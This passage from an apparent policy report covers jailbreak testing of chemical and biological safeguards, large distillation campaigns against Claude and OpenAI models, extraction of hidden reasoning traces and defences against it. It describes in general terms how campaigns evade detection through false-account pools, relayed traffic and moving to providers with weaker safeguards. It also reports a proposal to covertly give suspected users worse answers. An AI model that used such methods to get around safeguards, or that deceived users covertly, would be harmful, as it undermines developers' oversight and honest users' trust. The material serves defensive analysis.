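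Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. It also develops safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks.

Researchers have published much less about chemical safeguards than about biological ones. The WMDP test has 1,273 questions in biology and 408 in chemistry, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). The chemistry scores are therefore less certain. The report gives Meta's Llama 4 Maverick a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points in chemistry and 1.8 in biology. Other tests don't separate the two fields. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), for example, puts chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks into a single category.

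Biology also has studies that examine earlier tests. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many questions no longer distinguish newer models from older ones. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the transcripts of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with novices and found that the models had often given wrong advice. This matters for safeguards because newer models make fewer such mistakes and could help novices more. Developers would learn from a similar study in chemistry whether the main obstacle for novices is bad advice, which better models will remove, or a lack of practical skill.

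### One domain or two

There are good reasons to use the same defences for biology and chemistry. FAR.AI's July 2026 test of four models found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*. The attacks that experts assembled were far more likely than random combinations to work in three or more fields. A developer that fixes such a weakness in biology may therefore protect chemistry too. Some dangerous substances also belong to both fields. Ricin, for example, is a plant poison covered by both the chemical and the biological weapons treaties.

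Gray Swan's results point the same way, since the three models in the table rank in the same order in both fields. But GPT-6.2 Astra's biological rate is about twice its chemical rate, while Gemini 4 Neon's rates are nearly equal, so a developer cannot calculate a model's rate in one field from its rate in the other. The questions in the two fields may also differ in difficulty, so the lower chemical rates do not necessarily mean that the chemical safeguards are stronger.

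The evidence therefore supports using the same defences for biology and chemistry, with separate rules and tests for each. A rule about altering a virus does not help a filter judge a question about phosgene in a plastics factory, and a biology score does not measure how well the filter handles such questions. Developers could close much of the gap in chemistry testing by reporting how many dangerous requests their safeguards miss and how many ordinary ones they block, using questions from people who work in factories and drug laboratories.

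## The distillation campaigns against Claude and Anthropic's defences

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but it says that Chinese AI companies have used Claude to train their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, it accused three of them, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of making more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

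MiniMax made more than 13 million of the exchanges, mainly to copy Claude's skill at programming and at using software tools in long tasks. Moonshot made 3.4 million to copy the same skills, as well as data analysis, image recognition and operating a computer. It later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

DeepSeek made about 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the total. In some of them, it had Claude grade answers against written criteria, probably to use the grades as rewards in training. It also had Claude write alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as ones about dissidents, probably to train its own models to avoid censored topics.

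It is unclear how much this helped. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares this with the estimated 6.4 billion tokens in one of the datasets behind DeepSeek's R1 model. It says that even a third of the extracted tokens would exceed that dataset "by orders of magnitude". A third would in fact be 8 to 21 times as large. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, its own share would be smaller than the dataset.

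Lambert himself is more cautious. In his newsletter Interconnects, he explains that most distillation uses many tokens to clean and refine existing data, which yields only a few good training tokens. He thinks the three campaigns had a very mixed impact, but notes that the companies may have used Claude in other ways that nobody tracked.

### The campaigns reported in September

Anthropic reported much larger numbers in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the threat report that also described the five biology cases. Anthropic accused seven companies and gave minimum counts for five of them. The daily averages below are those counts divided by the number of days in each period.

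| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The total is about 190 million. DeepSeek ranks below Moonshot only because Anthropic counted DeepSeek's traffic for two weeks instead of three months. At its July rate, DeepSeek would have passed its February count in just over four hours.

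In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic had already accused Alibaba and attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two counts cannot be added. The table's higher figure could come from heavier use in June and July, since Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or from older traffic that Anthropic linked to Alibaba only later.

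The companies also used Claude for purposes other than producing training examples. Alibaba used it to help build its systems for developing models, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept some of the exchanges for training. These customers thought they were using a Chinese model. One customer, who Anthropic believes is linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a single person. Another exposed working passwords for a Russian government database.

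There are no counts for the other two companies. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models, apparently to collect its customers' exchanges. Anthropic cannot count a company's purchases by monitoring Claude's use, so Anthropic's totals may understate how much of Claude's output these companies obtained.

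In its September report, Anthropic also addressed whether copying is a safety problem as well as a commercial one. It found in its own research that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity even if the exchanges used to train it contain little about those subjects. If so, a filter on biology questions would not stop a copy from becoming more dangerous in biology. But Anthropic published no figures or method for this research.

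### How Anthropic identifies a company, and who has checked

Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in its attributions. In February it relied on internet addresses, technical data sent with each request, and reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It used the request data to trace activity to individual researchers at DeepSeek, and found that the data matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. The timing of MiniMax's traffic fitted the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

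Shared accounts make it harder to tell which company sent a request. The companies reach Claude through resellers known as proxy services or "transfer stations", which open accounts in bulk under false identities and serve many customers at once. Some accounts in a pool that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic could therefore attribute some of one company's traffic to another.

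The accused companies have said little. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu did not immediately respond to the Associated Press in September, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

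Others have replied on behalf of the accused companies. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American accusations baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote an expert, Tian Feng, who calls Anthropic's June accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

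Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. Anthropic gives totals and describes methods, but has not released the logs or account records behind them. The strongest outside support is a joint advisory that three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published on 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun. Anthropic had not accused StepFun, so the agencies probably had other sources too. But they mention only billions of tokens and millions of exchanges, which is too vague to check Anthropic's counts.

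Reuters has found evidence that does not depend on the US government or the American AI companies. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, and found that distillation from American models had become a mainstream industrial practice in China, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. This makes the accusations more plausible, but does not confirm the number of exchanges or the use of false accounts.

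### Detection by account behaviour

A single request rarely reveals a distillation campaign, so Anthropic looks for patterns across many requests. It gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Anthropic becomes suspicious when variations of this prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill, arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

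Even the volume of requests can look normal if an operator spreads them across many accounts. In one ten-day period, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts. Each account averaged fewer than six requests per day, which is fewer than many ordinary users send. At Alibaba's peak, the average was about 850 requests per account per day.

The detector therefore has to identify accounts run by the same operator. Suppose 1,000 accounts each send 50 similarly worded algebra questions a day. They could belong to pupils at a large school who use the same textbook, in which case the traffic should come from one town, stop at night and fall at weekends. In a distillation campaign, the accounts might have different names but share a dozen payment cards, connect from many countries and send as many questions at three in the morning as at noon. No single sign is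 conclusive, and a company that banned accounts merely for asking similar questions would also ban the pupils.

CNAS sorts the signs into four kinds: what the requests ask for, who holds the account, where the connection comes from, and how the account behaves over time. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises examples from the September advisory, including nonstop use, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once, and sudden changes in an account's identifying details. DeepSeek's accounts showed several such signs in February, including shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

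Relayed traffic weakens the first kind of evidence. Moonshot forwarded requests that its customers had written for their own purposes, so the wording varied as much as that of Claude's ordinary users' requests. Proxy services also mix distillation traffic with unrelated requests. In these cases, Anthropic has to rely mostly on payments, network connections and timing.

Bans have a limited effect because a proxy service can open new accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to another pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together. It can also require suspicious users to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail.

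### The defences described in October

On 12 October Anthropic described its newer defences and claimed that they had cut the data taken by distillers by 90% to 99%. These defences mainly protect Claude's reasoning traces.

**Limits on moving the reasoning.** Businesses connect their software to Claude through an interface called the API. The API encrypts Claude's reasoning before sending it to the customer's software, which sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. Distillers had found ways to make Claude reveal the encrypted reasoning. Under a measure Anthropic calls preserved thinking, the API checks that the earlier conversation has not changed since Claude produced the reasoning. If it has changed, the API returns an error, or drops the reasoning if the customer has chosen that option.

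The check began with API accounts opened on or after 31 August, where Anthropic saw the most abuse, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. It covers all API accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On several recent models, only the account that produced a piece of encrypted reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it. A distiller who loses an account can therefore do much less with the reasoning collected through it. Anthropic also stops older, less protected models from reading the reasoning of newer ones, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*.

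This also affects honest developers. Many programs shorten a long conversation by rewriting its earlier parts, or change Claude's tools halfway through a task, and their developers may have to adapt them. If developers let the API drop the reasoning instead, Claude may write considerably more text, which they pay for. People who use Claude only through Anthropic's own apps don't have to change anything.

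**A classifier for extraction attempts.** Anthropic also runs a two-stage classifier that looks for requests meant to expose Claude's full reasoning. Such a request can be suspicious by itself, so Anthropic can use much the same approach as in biology. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic describes the system as "roughly as robust" as its protection against bioweapons, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. The comparison is hard to interpret because Anthropic has published no figures on how well its current biology filter resists attack. Staff and outside testers tried to get past the distillation classifier, and Anthropic fixed the weaknesses they found.

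**Faster action against accounts.** Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation. It also limits how much persistent abusers can use Claude and charges for some blocked requests, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. International Business Times UK reports that bans often came within two hours of the start of a campaign, while KultureGeek says "sometimes". If only some bans were that fast, the typical delay could be longer. At Alibaba's peak rate, a campaign could collect about 250,000 exchanges in two hours, although a new campaign might start more slowly.

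Anthropic says these measures have cost it significant revenue, because the distillers were paying for trillions of tokens. This is some evidence that the company takes the problem seriously, though it also gains if its competitors fall behind.

### How to read the 90–99% figure

Anthropic reports both a fall of 90% to 99% and a 10- to 100-fold drop in the reasoning tokens that distillers extract. These appear to be the same result, since a tenfold drop is a fall of 90% and a hundredfold drop is a fall of 99%. The range is wider than the percentages suggest. If distillers used to extract a billion reasoning tokens a day, they might now extract anywhere from 10 million to 100 million.

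The figure covers reasoning tokens on Anthropic's own platform. It doesn't measure how many answers the distillers still collect, or how often they use Claude to grade another model's work or clean its training data. CNAS counts all three uses as distillation, and most of Zhipu's exchanges were for cleaning data.

Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects. Suppose distillers used to take 100 units of reasoning and Anthropic detected 80. If the new defences cut the true amount to 20, but the remaining distillers are the most careful and Anthropic detects only 4, it would measure a fall of 95% when the real fall was 80%. It could instead underestimate the fall if better detection reveals extraction it used to miss. Anthropic described its evidence as early, and no outsider has audited it.

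An auditor with access to the logs could check a sample of the accounts that Anthropic attributed to distillers, then count extraction before and after the changes by the same rule. That would test Anthropic's attributions and arithmetic, but it would not reveal extraction that Anthropic failed to detect. Outsiders could test for that by running a mock campaign. They would open accounts without telling the staff who look for distillers, try to collect reasoning under the old defences and again under the new ones, and record how much they obtained and how soon each account was banned. Because they would know how much they had collected, they could measure the share that Anthropic missed. Training a separate small model on each collection would then show whether the new defences made the collected reasoning less useful.

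### Movement to other providers

Later in October, the news site The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. Its sources said Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the two companies towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser. The models were Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters.

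The report relies on anonymous sources, and nobody has published records that confirm it. The timing fits only partly, because OpenAI had already linked a campaign that began in July to people associated with Moonshot, and Anthropic did not start limiting new API accounts until 31 August. Moonshot may have been copying from both companies all along and then shifted more of its effort to OpenAI.

Anthropic had seen something similar when Zhipu tried to copy Fable's skill in cybersecurity before releasing its GLM-5.3 model. Fable's safeguards got in the way, so Zhipu's staff turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they thought these had weaker safeguards. The security agencies describe systems that automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one. So a 90% fall in extraction from Claude could mean a much smaller fall in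 distillation overall.

Companies could limit this by sharing warning signs. Suppose a campaign sends 60,000 similar requests a day, split equally between three services, and each service investigates groups of accounts that send more than 30,000 a day. Each service receives only 20,000, so none of them investigates, even though the campaign's total is twice the threshold. If the services compared payment details and network addresses, they could see that the accounts belonged together. A company that had just banned a group of accounts could also warn the others before the same operator moved to their services.

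Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts, according to Music Business Worldwide. But Anthropic believes that antitrust law makes this harder and has asked Congress to help. Cloud companies are another obstacle because they sell access to the same models and handle the requests themselves. Amazon's cloud service promises customers that it won't share their requests or the model's answers with the model's developer. This protects honest customers' privacy, but it can also hide a campaign from the developer, which is best placed to recognise it. Cloud companies also have less reason to look for campaigns, since they earn money from whichever model a customer uses.

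### The policy response in the United States

On 23 April, in a memorandum known as NSTM-4, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. It promised to help companies defend themselves and to hold those entities accountable. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that would direct the government to identify, punish and deter such campaigns.

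In June, CNAS published recommendations for detecting and deterring distillation. The recommendations cover AI developers as well as the cloud companies and resellers that carry the traffic, since each sees different signs of distillation. CNAS also argues that the government should not wait for a precise measure of how much distillation helps China. Getting one would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

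Without such a measure, CNAS relies partly on companies' behaviour, arguing that they would not keep distilling models in a fiercely competitive market if it brought them nothing. This is persuasive, but it doesn't show whether the benefit is large enough to justify sanctions. The founder of ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, banned his AI staff from distilling other companies' models, reportedly because copying could narrow the gap with American companies but was unlikely to let ByteDance overtake them. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, another reported reason was fear of angering the White House.

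Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* makes the most detailed proposal for punishing distillers. It argues that distillers facing only technical defences can gain a lot and risk almost nothing. It proposes putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, so that exporting controlled American technology to them would require a licence. If that failed, the government would bar American cloud companies from supplying them with computing power for training, and finally cut them off from the American financial system.

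Zhipu's case suggests that the opening step would achieve little. The US government put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, for reasons unrelated to distillation, and Anthropic caught it distilling Claude in the summer of 2026. The list restricts what a company can buy from the United States but does not stop anyone from opening false accounts. Stronger sanctions might deter more, but the essay acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports. China's Ministry of Commerce has threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States uses distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

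The security agencies recommend that AI companies strengthen identity checks and share more information. They also suggest that a company secretly give suspected distillers worse answers or pass them to a weaker model. This would spoil the distillers' training data without prompting them to change their methods, but it would also harm honest customers suspected by mistake, who would not know they had anything to complain about. Anthropic withdrew a similar hidden measure from Fable 5 in June after researchers objected.

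Critics also accuse the American companies of a double standard, because they trained their own models on other people's work. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. Music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics, which it says it was entitled to use. The Ministry of Commerce adds that American developers distil Chinese models. Many of those models are free to download, and some licences allow distillation, so this comparison is weaker than the one with the books. The charge makes Anthropic a less sympathetic victim, but it is irrelevant to whether the campaigns took place.

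A better reason for caution is that Anthropic has an interest in the policy outcome. It has long supported limits on selling advanced chips to China, and it cited the February campaigns as further reason for those limits. It also wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal.

Distillation is not illegal in itself, and whether a model's outputs can count as trade secrets is unsettled. American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in July, according to The Straits Times. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

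## OpenAI's protection of reasoning traces

OpenAI's defences against distillation, like Anthropic's, mainly protect the reasoning trace. OpenAI hides the full trace and shows users a summary. In July 2026 it caught people trying to extract the hidden traces on a large scale. In November it described stronger defences and published an experiment on how much a student model gains from the traces.

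### Why a trace is worth more than an answer

A student model trained only on answers can learn the wrong method. Suppose the question is "A ticket costs £12 after a 20% discount. What was the full price?" From the answer alone, £15, the model might learn to add £3. It would then answer £43 instead of £50 for a ticket that costs £40 after the same discount. The reasoning trace rules this out because it shows the method: "£12 is 80% of the full price, so 10% is £1.50 and the full price is £15."

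Enough answers without reasoning traces would eventually correct the student model's mistakes, but it would need many more of them than if the traces were included. The number matters because, according to the Frontier Model Forum, a student's abilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs the distiller can obtain.

A summary such as "Worked back from the discounted price" falls somewhere in between. It names the method but leaves out the steps.

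### The campaign in July

OpenAI reported the July campaign on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The operators made hidden reasoning visible by manipulating their exchanges with the models. They did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into a database or stored conversations.

The activity began at a low volume on 1 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. It peaked on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests with the same extraction pattern. OpenAI had fully disrupted it by 28 July. Each user sent only about four of these requests on average during the peak, so a limit on requests per user would have caught very little. OpenAI later found similar prompts from more than 15,000 users, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*

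OpenAI did not say how many of the 16,000 requests succeeded. If all of them had, and each had produced 10,000 tokens of reasoning (a length assumed for illustration), the operators would have collected 160 million tokens, or 2.5% of the 6.4 billion tokens in one of the datasets used to train DeepSeek's R1. The peak was also far smaller than the campaigns against Claude, although those mostly collected ordinary answers.

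OpenAI believes that people associated with Moonshot AI were at the core of the campaign. It isn't sure that all the operators belonged to one group, and it did not say how many of the users it had linked to Moonshot. Business Today raises the possibility that Moonshot used the material to train Kimi K3. Most of the material probably came too late for that, because Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, eight days before the campaign peaked. Moonshot could have used the smaller amount from early July for Kimi K3 and the rest for later models.

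OpenAI responded by blocking a method that someone with another user's encrypted reasoning could have used to read it. It also added checks that withhold answers that might expose reasoning, and worked with outside providers against accounts that had come through their services. It had not yet given the partner-hosted versions of its models the same level of protection.

The weakness also affected other companies. According to Tom's Hardware, independent researchers had tested related attacks on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July and reported them to the companies. After the companies acknowledged the report, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks.

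### The defences of November

OpenAI described its newer defences in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November, three days after it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It says these defences are now closer to its safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. As with its biology monitor, the model's training is only one of several layers.

OpenAI trains the model to recognise and refuse attempts to extract its reasoning, partly by using attacks that worked in the past. The model must still answer ordinary requests for an explanation, such as when a pupil asks "How did you get £15?" to learn the method rather than to see the hidden trace.

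Separate classifiers check incoming requests for extraction attempts and outgoing text for leaked reasoning. The output check covers both the model's answers and the data it sends to outside tools, since reasoning could leak through either.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI limits where anyone can reuse the encrypted reasoning that its API returns. If someone changes a message in a conversation with a GPT-6.2 model, the API discards the reasoning that came after that message. Older models with weaker protection can't read GPT-6.2 reasoning at all. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* adds that the limits also apply between organisations.

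OpenAI looks beyond single requests for groups of accounts that work together, and acts against the whole group. These actions have affected thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the pace rose sharply over the summer, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

Like Anthropic's version, OpenAI's protection also burdens honest developers. A program that rewrites earlier messages may get slower, worse and more expensive answers, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). Developers can avoid this by adding to a conversation without rewriting it, or by shortening it with OpenAI's own function.

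Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not publish how many legitimate requests its extraction classifiers block. Without that figure, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI achieved its results partly by more often refusing ordinary questions about how the model reached an answer.

OpenAI changed its usage policies on the same day. They now explicitly forbid attempts to extract protected reasoning. They also forbid using OpenAI's models to write training data, grade answers or select data for a competing model, even on someone else's behalf. Companies need OpenAI's approval before they resell direct access to the models. This requirement is aimed at the kind of intermediary that carried much of the traffic in the campaigns against Claude, but resellers that already use false identities are unlikely to seek approval.

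### What the extraction test measured

OpenAI tested the defences with six AI models acting as attackers. The attackers adapted to the target's behaviour and had only the information available to an outside user. The table gives their average success rates.

| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
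| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Success fell 270-fold for earlier reasoning and about 25-fold for current reasoning, so earlier reasoning, once the easier target, is now the harder one. The limits on reuse probably explain some of this change, because they apply to reasoning that has already left OpenAI's service. OpenAI can't withhold current reasoning from the model, which needs it to answer.

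A distiller who makes enough attempts can obtain some traces even at a low success rate. If each of the 16,000 requests in July had counted as one attempt in this test, they would have produced 8,640 traces at a 54.0% success rate, 144 at 0.9% and 32 at 0.2%. Thirty-two traces are of little use for training a model. These estimates are rough because an adaptive attack can take several exchanges.

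One of the attacking models may be stronger than the averages suggest. If the six models made equal numbers of attempts, a 0.9% average could mean that five always failed and one, which a distiller would then use, succeeded 5.4% of the time. People may also find methods that the automated attackers missed. One reliable method would matter more than any average, because a distiller could use it thousands of times.

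The two columns also differ in model and safeguards, so the test doesn't show how much each layer contributed. GPT-6.2 Astra was less resistant to jailbreaks than its predecessor in some other tests, so a general improvement in refusing is unlikely to explain the whole fall. OpenAI has begun to add some of the new protections to GPT-6 Astra. Repeating the test on that model would show how much they achieve without a change of model.

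OpenAI built the attackers, ran the test and published the result itself, so a mock campaign by outsiders would be as useful for testing OpenAI's defences as for testing Anthropic's.

### What a student gains from full traces

The defences burden honest users, so they are worthwhile only if the traces substantially improve the student model. OpenAI tested this by training two copies of the same student on an Astra-class teacher's work on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. One copy learned from the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that users normally see. The other also learned from the exact reasoning traces.

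Each student first learned to reproduce the teacher's material through supervised fine-tuning. A light round of reinforcement learning then rewarded the student for correct results on tasks it attempted. OpenAI evaluated both students on two cybersecurity tests, with different limits on how much they could write while working on a task, up to about 520,000 tokens.

| Test | Stage and budget | Student with summaries | Student with full traces |
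|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | After fine-tuning, largest budget | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning, largest budget | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning, about 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After fine-tuning, largest budget | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning, largest budget | 30.6% | 38.4% |

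With the largest budget, the student with full traces did better on both tests at both stages. Its 9.8-point lead on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning is substantial. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 led the older Chinese model GLM-5.2 by 7.8 points on the same test in a British and American government evaluation, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The set-ups differ, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

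The student with full traces lost its advantage at smaller token budgets. After reinforcement learning, the student with summaries scored 4.4 points higher on ExploitBench at a budget of about 16,000 tokens. OKDIARIO reports that the student with full traces stayed ahead only at the largest budget tested. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* says more loosely that it kept its lead at "higher" budgets.

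The reversal may occur because a student trained on long traces learns to reason at length and reaches its length limit before it finishes. It may also be partly chance, since 4.4 points equals full credit for fewer than two of the 41 flaws.

The largest budget is probably the relevant one for someone planning a serious cyberattack, because they would run the copied model themselves and could pay for long reasoning on an important target. Someone who wanted a cheap tool to use against many targets might gain nothing from the traces.

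Reinforcement learning raised scores more than the traces did. On both tests, the student that never saw a trace scored higher after reinforcement learning than the student with full traces had scored before it. On SEC-bench Pro, the full-trace student's lead shrank from 11.8 points to 7.8. A company with enough computing power and good practice tasks can therefore make up for some of what it can't extract.

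OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning traces can limit the transfer of cyber abilities. The scores support this conclusion for a student model allowed to reason at length. They don't measure how much ability transfers through the visible answers and summaries, because OpenAI used those as the baseline. It tested only one student model and plans further experiments with other students and training methods.

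Protecting the traces is a way to make copying slower and more expensive. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that such technical measures alone are unlikely to be enough, because distillation can remain attractive even when it costs more or produces a worse copy.

### Whether the result carries over to biology and chemistry

OpenAI mentions biology as a danger in its announcement, but the study measured only cyber skills. The result may not carry over to biology or chemistry, where there are reasons to expect full traces to give a student either a larger or a smaller advantage.

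Software can check almost immediately whether an attack on a program worked, so a developer can reward a student model for thousands of successes without paying people to judge them. A biology experiment may take weeks and need a laboratory, so reinforcement learning would help a student model less in biology, and the teacher's reasoning might be harder to replace. But many biology questions depend on particular facts, which a student model can learn from final answers. Reasoning traces also won't teach it the practical skills that the novices in the laboratory trial lacked.

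Some evidence suggests that a distiller can produce a more dangerous model without using dangerous material. Kaunismaa and colleagues reported in January 2026 that training an open model on harmless answers can raise its skill in harmful chemistry. Anthropic has made a similar claim about biology without publishing figures. Neither result isolates the effect of the reasoning traces. OpenAI could measure that effect by repeating its study with a teacher model that does ordinary chemistry and a test such as DualChem.

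### Altering the trace instead of hiding it

Hiding the trace prevents honest users from checking the model's reasoning. Some researchers are therefore trying to make traces that users can read but that are of little use for training.

The best-known method comes from *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani and colleagues, 2025). A language model chooses each token by giving every candidate a score and turning the scores into probabilities. The method changes the scores:

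adjusted score = teacher's score + λ × *d*

Here *d* is an estimate of how much training on that token would worsen a student's performance. The teacher's owner doesn't know which student a distiller will use, so the owner calculates *d* with a stand-in called a proxy student. The number λ sets the strength of the effect, and at λ = 0 the teacher writes normally.

Adding 1 to a token's score multiplies its probability by about 2.7, relative to the other tokens. With three candidates and invented values of *d*, the rule works like this:

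| Candidate | *d* | Probability at λ = 0 | At λ = 1 | At λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual next word | 0 | 60.0% | 34.6% | 14.9% |
| A reasonable alternative | 1 | 39.0% | 61.1% | 71.5% |
| Nonsense | 2 | 1.0% | 4.3% | 13.6% |

At a moderate strength, the teacher mostly switches to another reasonable word, and readers may not notice. At a higher strength, about one word in seven is nonsense. The method needs enough words that suit the teacher's argument but mislead a student.

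Savani and colleagues compared this method with ordinary sampling at settings where the teacher was equally accurate with either. Students trained on the altered traces did significantly worse on both datasets.

Later work found that readers can often notice the change. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes altered traces with broken grammar, meaningless tokens and endless repetition. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found traces that switched to another language even though the question was in English. The teacher still reached the right answer in such cases, so a test of its accuracy alone would miss the damage. Visible damage defeats the purpose of showing the trace to honest users and lets a distiller identify which traces to throw away.

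Researchers have tried gentler changes. *Hiding in Plain Sight* makes the alteration harder to detect by using the finding that a few sentences in a trace have an outsized influence on the rest. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites the trace after the teacher has finished it. The rewrite is meant to keep the information, which the researchers checked partly by asking people to compare the two versions.

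A distiller can respond to any of these methods by filtering the traces, having another model rewrite them, or continuing the student's training to remove the bad habits. Haghifam and co-authors reported in June 2026 that students that adapt recover about 50% more than earlier tests had suggested.

Reinforcement learning is an obvious way to adapt, because it rewards the student for correct results whatever the altered traces taught it. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that it works. The paper's experiments with antidistillation sampling tested only three strengths of the effect, on a student with half a billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the large models that Moonshot or DeepSeek would train. But they are consistent with OpenAI's study, in which a student trained without traces did better after reinforcement learning than another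 student had done from the traces alone. A developer that tests altered traces only on a student fresh from fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning, will probably overestimate the protection.

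## Open-weight models and safeguards after release

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, run the model on their own hardware and change it. Moonshot's Kimi models, Reflection AI's Beam and OpenAI's gpt-oss are all open-weight. Most of the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI put around their own services do not apply when someone runs one of these models privately.

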